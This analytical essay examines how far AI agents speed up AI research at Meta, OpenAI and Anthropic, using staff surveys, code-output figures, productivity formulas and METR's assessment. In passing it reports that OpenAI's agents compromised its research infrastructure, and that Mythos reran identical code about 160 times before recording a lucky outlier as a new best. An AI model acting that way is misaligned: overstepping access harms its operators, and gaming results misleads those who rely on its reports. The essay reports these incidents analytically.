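Meta, by contrast, was short of researchers. In June 2025 it made a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and brought in Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to help lead a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Fortune (2025). The deal gave Meta 49% of Scale.

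Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly kept a "literal list" of the researchers he wanted (Fortune, 2025). Meta hired four researchers from OpenAI on a single Friday, according to *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025). Meta had already hired three others from OpenAI's Zürich office.

The best-known figure for Meta's offers comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of its rival OpenAI. He claimed that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, Nolan (2025) reported in *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*. For comparison, the median chief executive of an S&P company made $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

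Altman's claim was probably misleading. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that $100 million was the total pay offered to some new hires, not a signing bonus, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers from Zürich, denied getting a $100 million bonus. The Decoder suggested that Altman might have been trying to disrupt Meta's hiring by making candidates expect more.

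Even the largest packages were small next to what Meta spent on infrastructure. In July 2025 the company told investors to expect capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion that year, so a $100 million package was less than 0.2% of the total. The Scale deal equaled about a fifth of that spending.

Meta couldn't hire everyone it wanted, even with the money it offered. The Decoder (2025), citing CNBC, reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who had started his own company, turned down both a buyout offer and a personal pitch from Zuckerberg.

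Axios reported in April 2026 that Meta had released Muse Spark, its first model under Wang. That was a little over nine months after the hiring spree began. The model evidently didn't put Meta in the lead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on AI in the second quarter, named OpenAI and Anthropic as the leaders. It argued that Meta had never produced a cutting-edge general-purpose model and blamed "dysfunction and leadership churn".

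This is one blogger's opinion and isn't based on a test of Muse Spark, and Meta has since released another model. But if the essay is roughly right, hiring excellent researchers wasn't enough to give Meta a leading model within a year.

The essay's second example of a company with compute but not enough of the right people is Elon Musk's xAI. It built two gigantic data centers in record time but kept losing key staff and couldn't make use of one of them, so it was handing that data center over to Anthropic.

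### What the offers reveal

Meta's offers show that a few people are extremely valuable to a company with plenty of chips. Khandelwal and colleagues give a price of roughly $30,000 per H100, so the 350,000 chips Meta announced would cost about $10.5 billion. A researcher who found a way to get 1% more out of them would be worth about $105 million to Meta, while the same discovery would be worth only about $1,200 to a university group with four H100s.

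More compute raises the value of an extra researcher whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements. In the general formula, the marginal product of labor, meaning the output that a little more labor adds, is

0.55 × (Y / L)^(1/σ)

where Y is research output and L is labor. If a lab gets ten times the experiment compute with the same staff, an extra unit of labor becomes 2.8 times as valuable at σ = 0.5, 2.8 times at σ = 1 and 2.0 times at σ = 2. High pay at a company rich in compute is therefore no help in determining σ. It does count against the idea that labor is nearly worthless when compute is the main constraint, which is also the lesson of the cost-share argument.

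But Meta wasn't paying for hours of coding. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, so $100 million would pay about 285 of them for a year. If Meta had mainly needed more coding, hiring many good engineers would have been much cheaper.

Meta was hiring partly for leadership, which is why Wang and the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman were among its most prominent recruits. It was also hiring for research taste and know-how. Someone who has spent years at OpenAI knows which ideas failed in large tests, so hiring that person can save Meta from repeating those experiments. Such hires can substitute for compute, but only because another lab used the compute first. An AI coder could write the code for such an experiment in an afternoon, but Meta would still have to run it to learn that the idea fails.

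Top researchers also want chips. Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that recruits were asking for the fewest people to manage and the most GPUs. The same is true at Nvidia, which designs the chips. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint is that "they want more GPUs". He said that getting them more compute is now one of his main jobs.

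## OpenAI in 2026: more agents, more experiments, a steady capability trend

OpenAI has far more chips than any university, and its researchers now rely heavily on coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, run it and act on the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) measures how that reliance grew from January to August. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), extends the data to October and adds figures on how fast OpenAI's models are improving. Agents ran about 11 times as long in October as in May, but the models improved only a little faster than the long-run trend at the frontier.

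### What the agents do

OpenAI values agent use at the prices it charges outside developers. By that measure, its median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. The September figures come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
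| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

In October, the median researcher's agents would have cost an outside customer more than the salary of a junior research scientist at OpenAI, which is about $1,400 per working day. OpenAI presumably pays less to run them. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

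According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day in October. But an agent can run for hours and fail, so success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

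These gains can make a useless tool useful. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. With March's success rate, the task takes 2.8 hours on average, so the agent saves almost no time. With October's, it takes 2.1 hours. For a six-hour task with an hour of checking, the average falls from 6.2 hours, which is slower than working without an agent, to 4.9.

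OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to avoid tasks the agents couldn't do, success rates would have risen even if the agents hadn't improved.

Success also varies greatly by type of task. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

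| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Agents therefore do badly at some of the hardest engineering. The low figure for environments fits complaints from people who build them that AI makes it easy to produce bad ones.

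Agents are much better at helping researchers who get stuck. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Getting help from agents instead probably saves waiting time as well as work.

### A quarter of an hour or three hours

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam read the September data skeptically in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Even on tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam estimated that they reached 80% success on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that their July results were no better than the average since January. On METR's benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached 80% on three-hour tasks.

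He calculated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The lower end matches the earlier estimate based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

The November data weaken his claim that agents were barely improving, since success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. But OpenAI changed its method between the reports, so their figures don't form a single series.

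In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam answers that the task length at 80% success was still only about 16 minutes and grew slowly from June to October. His estimate is higher than OpenAI's own figure because he allowed for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes.

Naam's 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% are compatible because they describe different levels of reliability. An agent that works alone for weeks needs to be very reliable. If it must complete ten steps in a row and has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, it finishes only 11% of the time. But a researcher who checks every result can benefit from an agent that fails half the time. Naam's argument is therefore strong evidence against the idea that AI is about to do research without people, but much weaker evidence against the idea that AI speeds up research that people direct. He accepts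 that AI already makes researchers more productive.

Slow improvement at high reliability may not last, either. Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles math, where AI very quickly went from useless to superb, according to noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

### More code and more experiments

Code per active contributor at OpenAI has risen several-fold from its pre-2025 level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. Epoch AI tried to estimate how much labor such code represents by studying 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used three language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to write each accepted change.

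On 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work that would have taken at least 24 hours without assistance, up from 2% of days a year earlier. That 2% is a shaky baseline because it represents only two of 101 days. The third quarter of 2025 has a larger sample of 422 days. The share of days with work that would have taken at least 12 hours without assistance rose from 7% in that quarter to 25% in the second quarter of 2026.

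This is good evidence that engineers produce more code, but Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler. The estimates are also rough, with the highest of the three typically 2.5 times the lowest. Codex is also a product, so its code may be easier for AI to write than code for training models.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments, and in August the number per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that Codex use rose at the same time, but also that its available compute had grown significantly. Its spending on compute was on course to roughly triple in 2026. If experiments stay the same size and the number of researchers doesn't change, tripling the compute for experiments is enough to triple the number of experiments per person, whether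 researchers or Codex write the code.

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. One episode suggests that compute was already important. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline.

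These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in this group of workloads, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other work ready for the chips, as expected at a lab short of compute, but it is unknown whether that work was nearly as valuable.

### What staff would give up for their agents

OpenAI also asked research staff how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. iXBT reports that 101 people responded.

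Taken literally, the answers imply a labor uplift of about 1.67x. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can do as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's work by 1/0.6. The cautious estimate for coding that is five times faster is also 1.67x, but the match is a coincidence.

The compute answer then gives the exponents. If the full team with agents and 70% of its compute also does as much as it would without agents, the Cobb–Douglas formula requires

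1.67^a × 0.7^b = 1

where a is the exponent on labor and b the exponent on experiment compute. If they add up to 1, a is 0.41 and b is 0.59. Losing 1% of compute would then hurt more than losing 1% of staff, though not overwhelmingly so. The 0.41 lies within the range of 0.22 to 0.53 that Anthropic's accounts suggest, and it implies that agents make algorithmic progress 1.23x faster.

The survey also suggests that an agent's workday adds far less than a person's. If 5.7 agent workdays add 0.67 of a person, each adds roughly a tenth of a person.

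But nobody had to give anything up, so people who like their agents could easily name a large number. A team that really had to shrink would keep its best people. If the 40% it lost had been doing only 25% of the work, the implied uplift would be 1.33x instead of 1.67x.

The three-month limit is also a problem because a team could manage for that long with fewer people by running experiments it had already planned. That would make headcount seem less valuable than it is. Researchers who have reorganized their work around agents might also lose more by giving them up than they originally gained from them. The 1.23x is therefore only a rough impression, even though it was calculated with a formula.

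Infobae reports that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer. The result is impressive, but the choice was just as hypothetical, and some researchers may have preferred the newer model partly because an engineer needs managing.

### Who had the ideas

If agents begin to supply good ideas as well as code, a lab could get more from each experiment. OpenAI's researchers described only a small step in that direction between two models.

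For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central, though models helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 18, some of these researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the core ideas behind both models, according to Infobae.

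These are researchers' accounts of their own work, and credit for an idea that came out of a conversation is hard to divide. Staff still thought they were better than agents at choosing research directions. One pretraining researcher agreed but had no confidence that the advantage would last.

### A slightly faster trend

All this activity should eventually produce better models. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, these rates mean that effective compute is growing about 12x and 9x a year, respectively.

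OpenAI's rate is 1.17 times Epoch AI's, almost exactly the ratio the illustrative arithmetic gives for coding that is five times faster. The match could easily be luck, because the two rates cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. OpenAI's compute was also growing quickly.

A recent speedup could also be much larger than the average since August 2025 suggests. Until June 2026, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. If overall progress had become 1.5x faster that month and the index had registered it immediately, the 15-month average would have risen from 14 points a year to 16.3.

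In practice the effect takes longer to appear, because new methods must first go through tests and a final training run. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if you include unreleased models.

The index could also understate recent progress if models are close to the maximum score on many of its benchmarks. Pretraining loss avoids this problem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of OpenAI's models on text they hadn't trained on. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8.

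*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has fallen a great deal since GPT-5.3. That looks like a clear acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

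The acceleration may be real, but OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By*. Training with more compute can lower loss on its own, so the curve doesn't measure algorithmic progress.

Pauses in training explain little of the gap between agent use and the index. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Two weeks is 3% of the 15 months, so losing all progress in that time would have lowered the annual rate by about half a point. The incident also led researchers to move into safety work. Documented effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September,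 partly because existing staff moved from other research.

The remaining explanation is that only a small part of the extra agent work improves the models. By the survey's figures, algorithmic progress is 1.23x faster. If algorithms account for half the growth in effective compute, overall progress is 1.12x faster, which would raise the rate from 14 points a year to 15.6. An effect of this size fits the 16.4 without assuming any lag or saturation. But faster growth in compute could produce the same increase without any help from agents.

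## Anthropic, February to September 2026: eight times the code, less than twice the progress

Anthropic has published figures for each step from faster coding to faster progress, and the gains get smaller at each step. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to *When AI builds itself*, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Research staff estimated in March that AI multiplied their output by about four. Anthropic says, however, that AI has sped up its overall progress by less than a factor of two.

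### Asking the staff

Anthropic has repeatedly asked technical staff how much more productive its newest model makes them.

| Model | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | under 20 | 2x | over 3x |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | under 20 | 2x | 2.5x |
| Mythos Preview (March 2026) | 130 | about 4x | about 4x (geometric) |

The Opus 4.5 results come from a thread shared by the forum user wunan, and the Opus 4.6 results come from *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* by the writer Benjamin Todd. The mean fell between the two surveys even though Opus 4.6 was the better model. The first survey covered heavy users of AI, and in groups this small a few enthusiasts can move the average. Among 16 people, one person answering 8x instead of 2x raises the mean by almost 0.4.

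In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it.

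METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also shared some unpublished results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

### Speed against value

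These surveys are hard to interpret partly because "more productive" can refer to speed or value. Speed is how much longer today's tasks would have taken without AI. Value is how much more useful work a person gets done. The two differ because people choose different tasks when they have AI.

Suppose a researcher works a 40-hour week. With AI, she finishes core work that would have taken 60 hours by hand, plus dashboards and other extras that would have taken another 60. Her speed gain is 120/40, or 3x. But if an hour's worth of extras is a tenth as valuable as an hour's worth of core work, her value gain is 66/40, or 1.65x.

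Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median reported speed gain was 3x, while the medians for three versions of the value question ranged from 1.4x to 2x. One version asked how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, a team would need to replace them.

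Even the value answers may be too high. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of its early-2025 experiment. Programmers in that experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. METR also reviewed seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

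One project at Anthropic shows how coding can speed up without a comparable gain in value. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists it as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so nobody had thought it worth four years of an engineer's time.

If value gains at Anthropic are the same fraction of speed gains as in METR's survey, the reported 4x becomes 1.9x to 2.7x. This reduction may be too large, because Anthropic asked its staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra projects if people read the question carefully. Anthropic itself expects the true figure for March was somewhat below 4x.

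### How Anthropic gets from 4x to less than 2x

Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to judge whether AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or dramatically speed up progress, for example by doubling the pace. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks released in April, explains that only the part of a speedup caused by AI counts toward this threshold, not faster progress from more chips or staff.

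Progress appeared to speed up. Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, AECI scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods. The range is wide because the trend includes few models and most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview.

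Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had given them little help. It considers this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to show the public, because the research is secret. Outsiders can still check the claim roughly. The models available at the time were older, and the staff's median estimate for Opus 4.6 was 2x. With the illustrative exponent of 0.55 on labor, this makes algorithmic progress 1.46x faster, which is too little to explain even the smallest measured change in slope.

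Todd suggests that Anthropic may simply have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, so it was probably much bigger. He also reports outside estimates that place Mythos roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index.

For Mythos itself, Anthropic combined the staff's 4x with its own estimate of how much progress responds to researchers' output, and got an overall multiplier below 2x. Kwa quotes the card's stronger wording, that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling. Anthropic's explanation is that researchers also need compute to check promising ideas at scale.

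One Anthropic project shows why progress sped up less than code output. Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two people had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

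When Anthropic followed up on early stories of Mythos making major discoveries, those also turned out to be less impressive than first reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan rather than finding something by itself. In another session, after it had finished optimizing a program, Mythos ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and then recorded an outlier as a new best. Counting experiments would overstate how productive that session was.

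But the company ruled out a dramatic speedup mainly because the official in charge of its safety policy judged that Mythos wasn't close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones. In a separate survey, one of 18 employees thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. This is weaker evidence about speedups than about replacement, because a tool can make people much more productive without being able to do their jobs. METR had found the same gap in the February report. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but considers it unlikely.

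### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he objects that Anthropic never explained what its 4x meant. He would define it as serial labor acceleration, where 4x means that having AI is as useful as having no AI but every employee working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Making employees four times as fast is worth more than having four times as many, because people who work in parallel have to coordinate.

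Greenblatt doubts Anthropic had reached anywhere near 4x by this definition. His low-confidence guess is 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering alone. If he learned that 4x was right, he would cut his median forecast for fully automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

His model starts from the illustrative formula for algorithmic progress, labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. He then attributes about two thirds of overall AI progress to algorithms, with the rest coming from larger training runs. (The illustrative arithmetic used one half.) Four times the labor makes algorithmic progress about 2.1x faster, and overall progress

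2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75x

as fast. Doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5x faster, and so a labor uplift of 5.3x.

Anthropic estimates that doubling progress would require roughly ten times the uplift its staff reported, or about 40x. Greenblatt thinks 40x would much more than double progress, and he points out that the AI Futures Project's model requires only about 8x.

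Anthropic hasn't published its model, but two sets of assumptions reproduce its claim. If labor and compute combine as in Greenblatt's formula, the exponent on labor must be 0.25 instead of 0.55, and a 4x uplift makes overall progress about 1.3x faster. If Greenblatt's weights are right but labor and compute are complements, σ must be about 0.56, and a 4x uplift makes overall progress 1.5x faster. An exponent of 0.25 is within the range of 0.22 to 0.53 suggested by Anthropic's spending, so the company's claim is more defensible than Greenblatt allows.

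He is uncertain about his exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.3, doubling overall progress requires a labor uplift of 21x. At 0.7, it requires 3.7x, and Anthropic would already have crossed its threshold if its staff were right about the 4x.

Greenblatt's second objection is one he considers less important. Anthropic had argued that even if AI caused the recent acceleration, older models were responsible rather than Mythos. He replies that this should worry Anthropic more, because a more capable model would presumably speed up research even further.

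### From eight times the code to more than twice the research

In July, Kwa tried to estimate labor uplift from code output instead of asking people. He took Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code per contributor and assumed that coding used to take half a researcher's time. He also assumed that a line of code is as useful as before, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly.

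In the simplest version, research output is

code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83. This is the labor uplift before accounting for any limits from compute.

The cautious estimate of 1.67x assumed a fixed mix of work, and under that assumption the amount of code could at most double. If Anthropic's eightfold figure is accurate, its researchers must be writing far more code for every hour of other work.

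Kwa then allows coding and other work to be easier or harder to substitute for each other. With M as the growth in code, g as the speedup per hour of coding, and U as the labor uplift, his equations are

U = [0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here σ describes substitution between two kinds of labor and does not involve compute. For each σ, Kwa finds the g that makes M equal to 8.

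| σ between coding and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so the speedup must be very large to explain the extra code. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The balance is so close partly by chance, because near σ = 1 the two effects cancel exactly when code output grows by e², or about 7.39x, which is close to 8x.

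The result is much more sensitive to what share of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa keeps this at half for simplicity and says he is quite unsure of it. In the simplest version, a third gives exactly 2x and a fifth gives 1.5x.

AI may also speed up routine code much more than difficult code. Kwa models this with, for example, a 13.8x speedup for routine code and 2.4x for difficult code. The uplift is then 2.33x to 2.66x, depending on how much of the old coding time went to routine code.

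### Where the derivation can fail

The most obvious problem is that AI writes long-winded code. In METR's early-2025 experiment, the ten developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they had access. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4x, and Kwa's version with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

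Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than a factor of two. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of that later rise should be real.

Some of the new code has little value, like the extras in the speed example. The formulas partly allow for this because each additional piece of code adds less than the last. But people might produce even more low-value code than the formulas predict. Kwa suggests that if people choose sensibly, this work is at least 4% as valuable as the core code they could have written by hand, because most people get less than a 25x speedup on such tasks.

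Coding with AI is fun, though, so researchers may do more of it than their projects need. That would undermine the method, which uses how researchers spend their time as evidence of what is valuable.

If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7x, which gives an uplift of 1.63x. That is close to both Greenblatt's guess and the cautious estimate. The eightfold figure also covers everyone who contributes code, not only researchers. Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

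The simplest estimate also has an error that makes it too low. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3x faster, the estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5x, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. His method is better than counting lines of code, but it can't show that the uplift exceeds 2x until someone measures how much of Anthropic's new code is useful.

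### Checking the 3.5x threshold

Kwa guesses that overall R&D will be twice as fast when labor uplift reaches about 3.5x. Greenblatt's exponent gives the same doubling, but only for algorithmic progress, since 3.52^0.55 is 2.0. In a second step, which Kwa leaves out, Greenblatt attributes a third of overall progress to larger training runs. With that step included, a 3.52x uplift makes overall progress only 1.67x faster.

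| Labor uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress | Overall progress if the exponent on labor is one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27x | 1.18x | 1.10x |
| 2.5x (Kwa's estimate) | 1.66x | 1.44x | 1.24x |
| 3.52x (Kwa's threshold) | 2.00x | 1.67x | 1.35x |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 2.14x | 1.76x | 1.39x |
| 5.3x (Greenblatt's threshold) | 2.50x | 2.00x | 1.50x |

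Anthropic's wording allows both readings. The Mythos system card describes the threshold both as a doubling of "the pace of AI progress" and as two years of "AI R&D progress" in one. The choice matters because 3.5x is much closer to what the staff reported than 5.3x is.

Every row except the last is compatible with Anthropic's claim that overall progress is less than twice as fast. Code output can therefore increase greatly, and labor uplift can exceed 2x, while the overall speedup stays below 2x. Kwa still finds the situation alarming, because the threshold ignores growth in compute. If experiment compute grew eightfold over two years while labor uplift reached 3.52x, AI's own contribution would be 2x, but algorithmic progress would be 5.1x faster.

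### What Anthropic claimed in September

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

A share of work is hard to convert into a speedup. If the 26% took no human time and AI gave no help with the rest, the labor uplift would be 1/0.74, or 1.35x, and under Greenblatt's model, overall progress would be 1.12x as fast. Neither assumption is true. Supervising Claude takes time, which lowers the uplift, and AI also helps with work that people lead, which raises it.

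Leading a project doesn't show good research judgment either. Earlier in the year, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off track and asked its models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

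METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on September 22. METR asked whether the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Separating these questions avoids the confusion Greenblatt had complained about in the Mythos card. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

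Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that internal measures showed no lasting doubling of the company's pace due to AI. It also reports that external testing was consistent with this conclusion. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Opus 5 in July.

The summary of the Opus 5.5 card states only that this speedup is less than a sustained 2x due to AI. Greenblatt's 1.18x and the 1.76x implied by a fourfold labor uplift both fit that limit. The 1.9x estimated in November would also fit, as would a doubling that lasted only a few weeks or that AI only partly caused.

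## METR's inspection of Anthropic: progress twice as fast, and the dispute over why

From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic let METR's staff examine its internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

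METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training compute, and surveys of how much AI helped each team, thezvi reports. It also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the agreed topics excluded the most sensitive subjects. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, but that they let it use their models for free.

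Few people who study the question had expected the pace of progress to double. Thezvi writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Ideas get harder to find, and part of overall progress comes from larger training runs, so doubling the pace requires a very large increase in other inputs.

### What the 1.9x measures

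METR's main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two. METR is less certain in its overall judgment and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

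The unreleased models matter more than the small change from 1.7x to 1.9x suggests. As thezvi points out, with only the public models you could argue that scores jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept rising at the old rate. One unusually large training run could explain a single jump, but only a lasting cause could explain a steeper trend. The scores of Models 2 to 4 fit the steeper trend better, but outsiders can't test those models.

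The AECI measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, so METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks. Naam argues that such benchmarks favor clear-cut work over messy real research, though his critique uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can grade the answer, so progress could have become twice as fast on the AECI but sped up much less on messier work. METR also saw evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, according to a German reprint of its summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

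METR also notes that its estimate could be too high if Anthropic's earlier pace was unusually slow. If the company's normal pace before October 2025 was 20% faster than the measured pace, the acceleration would be 1.6x instead of 1.9x. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, but OpenAI's internal index has grown only 1.17 times as fast as Epoch AI's long-run trend. This is some reason to suspect that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up.

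### Why METR credits AI

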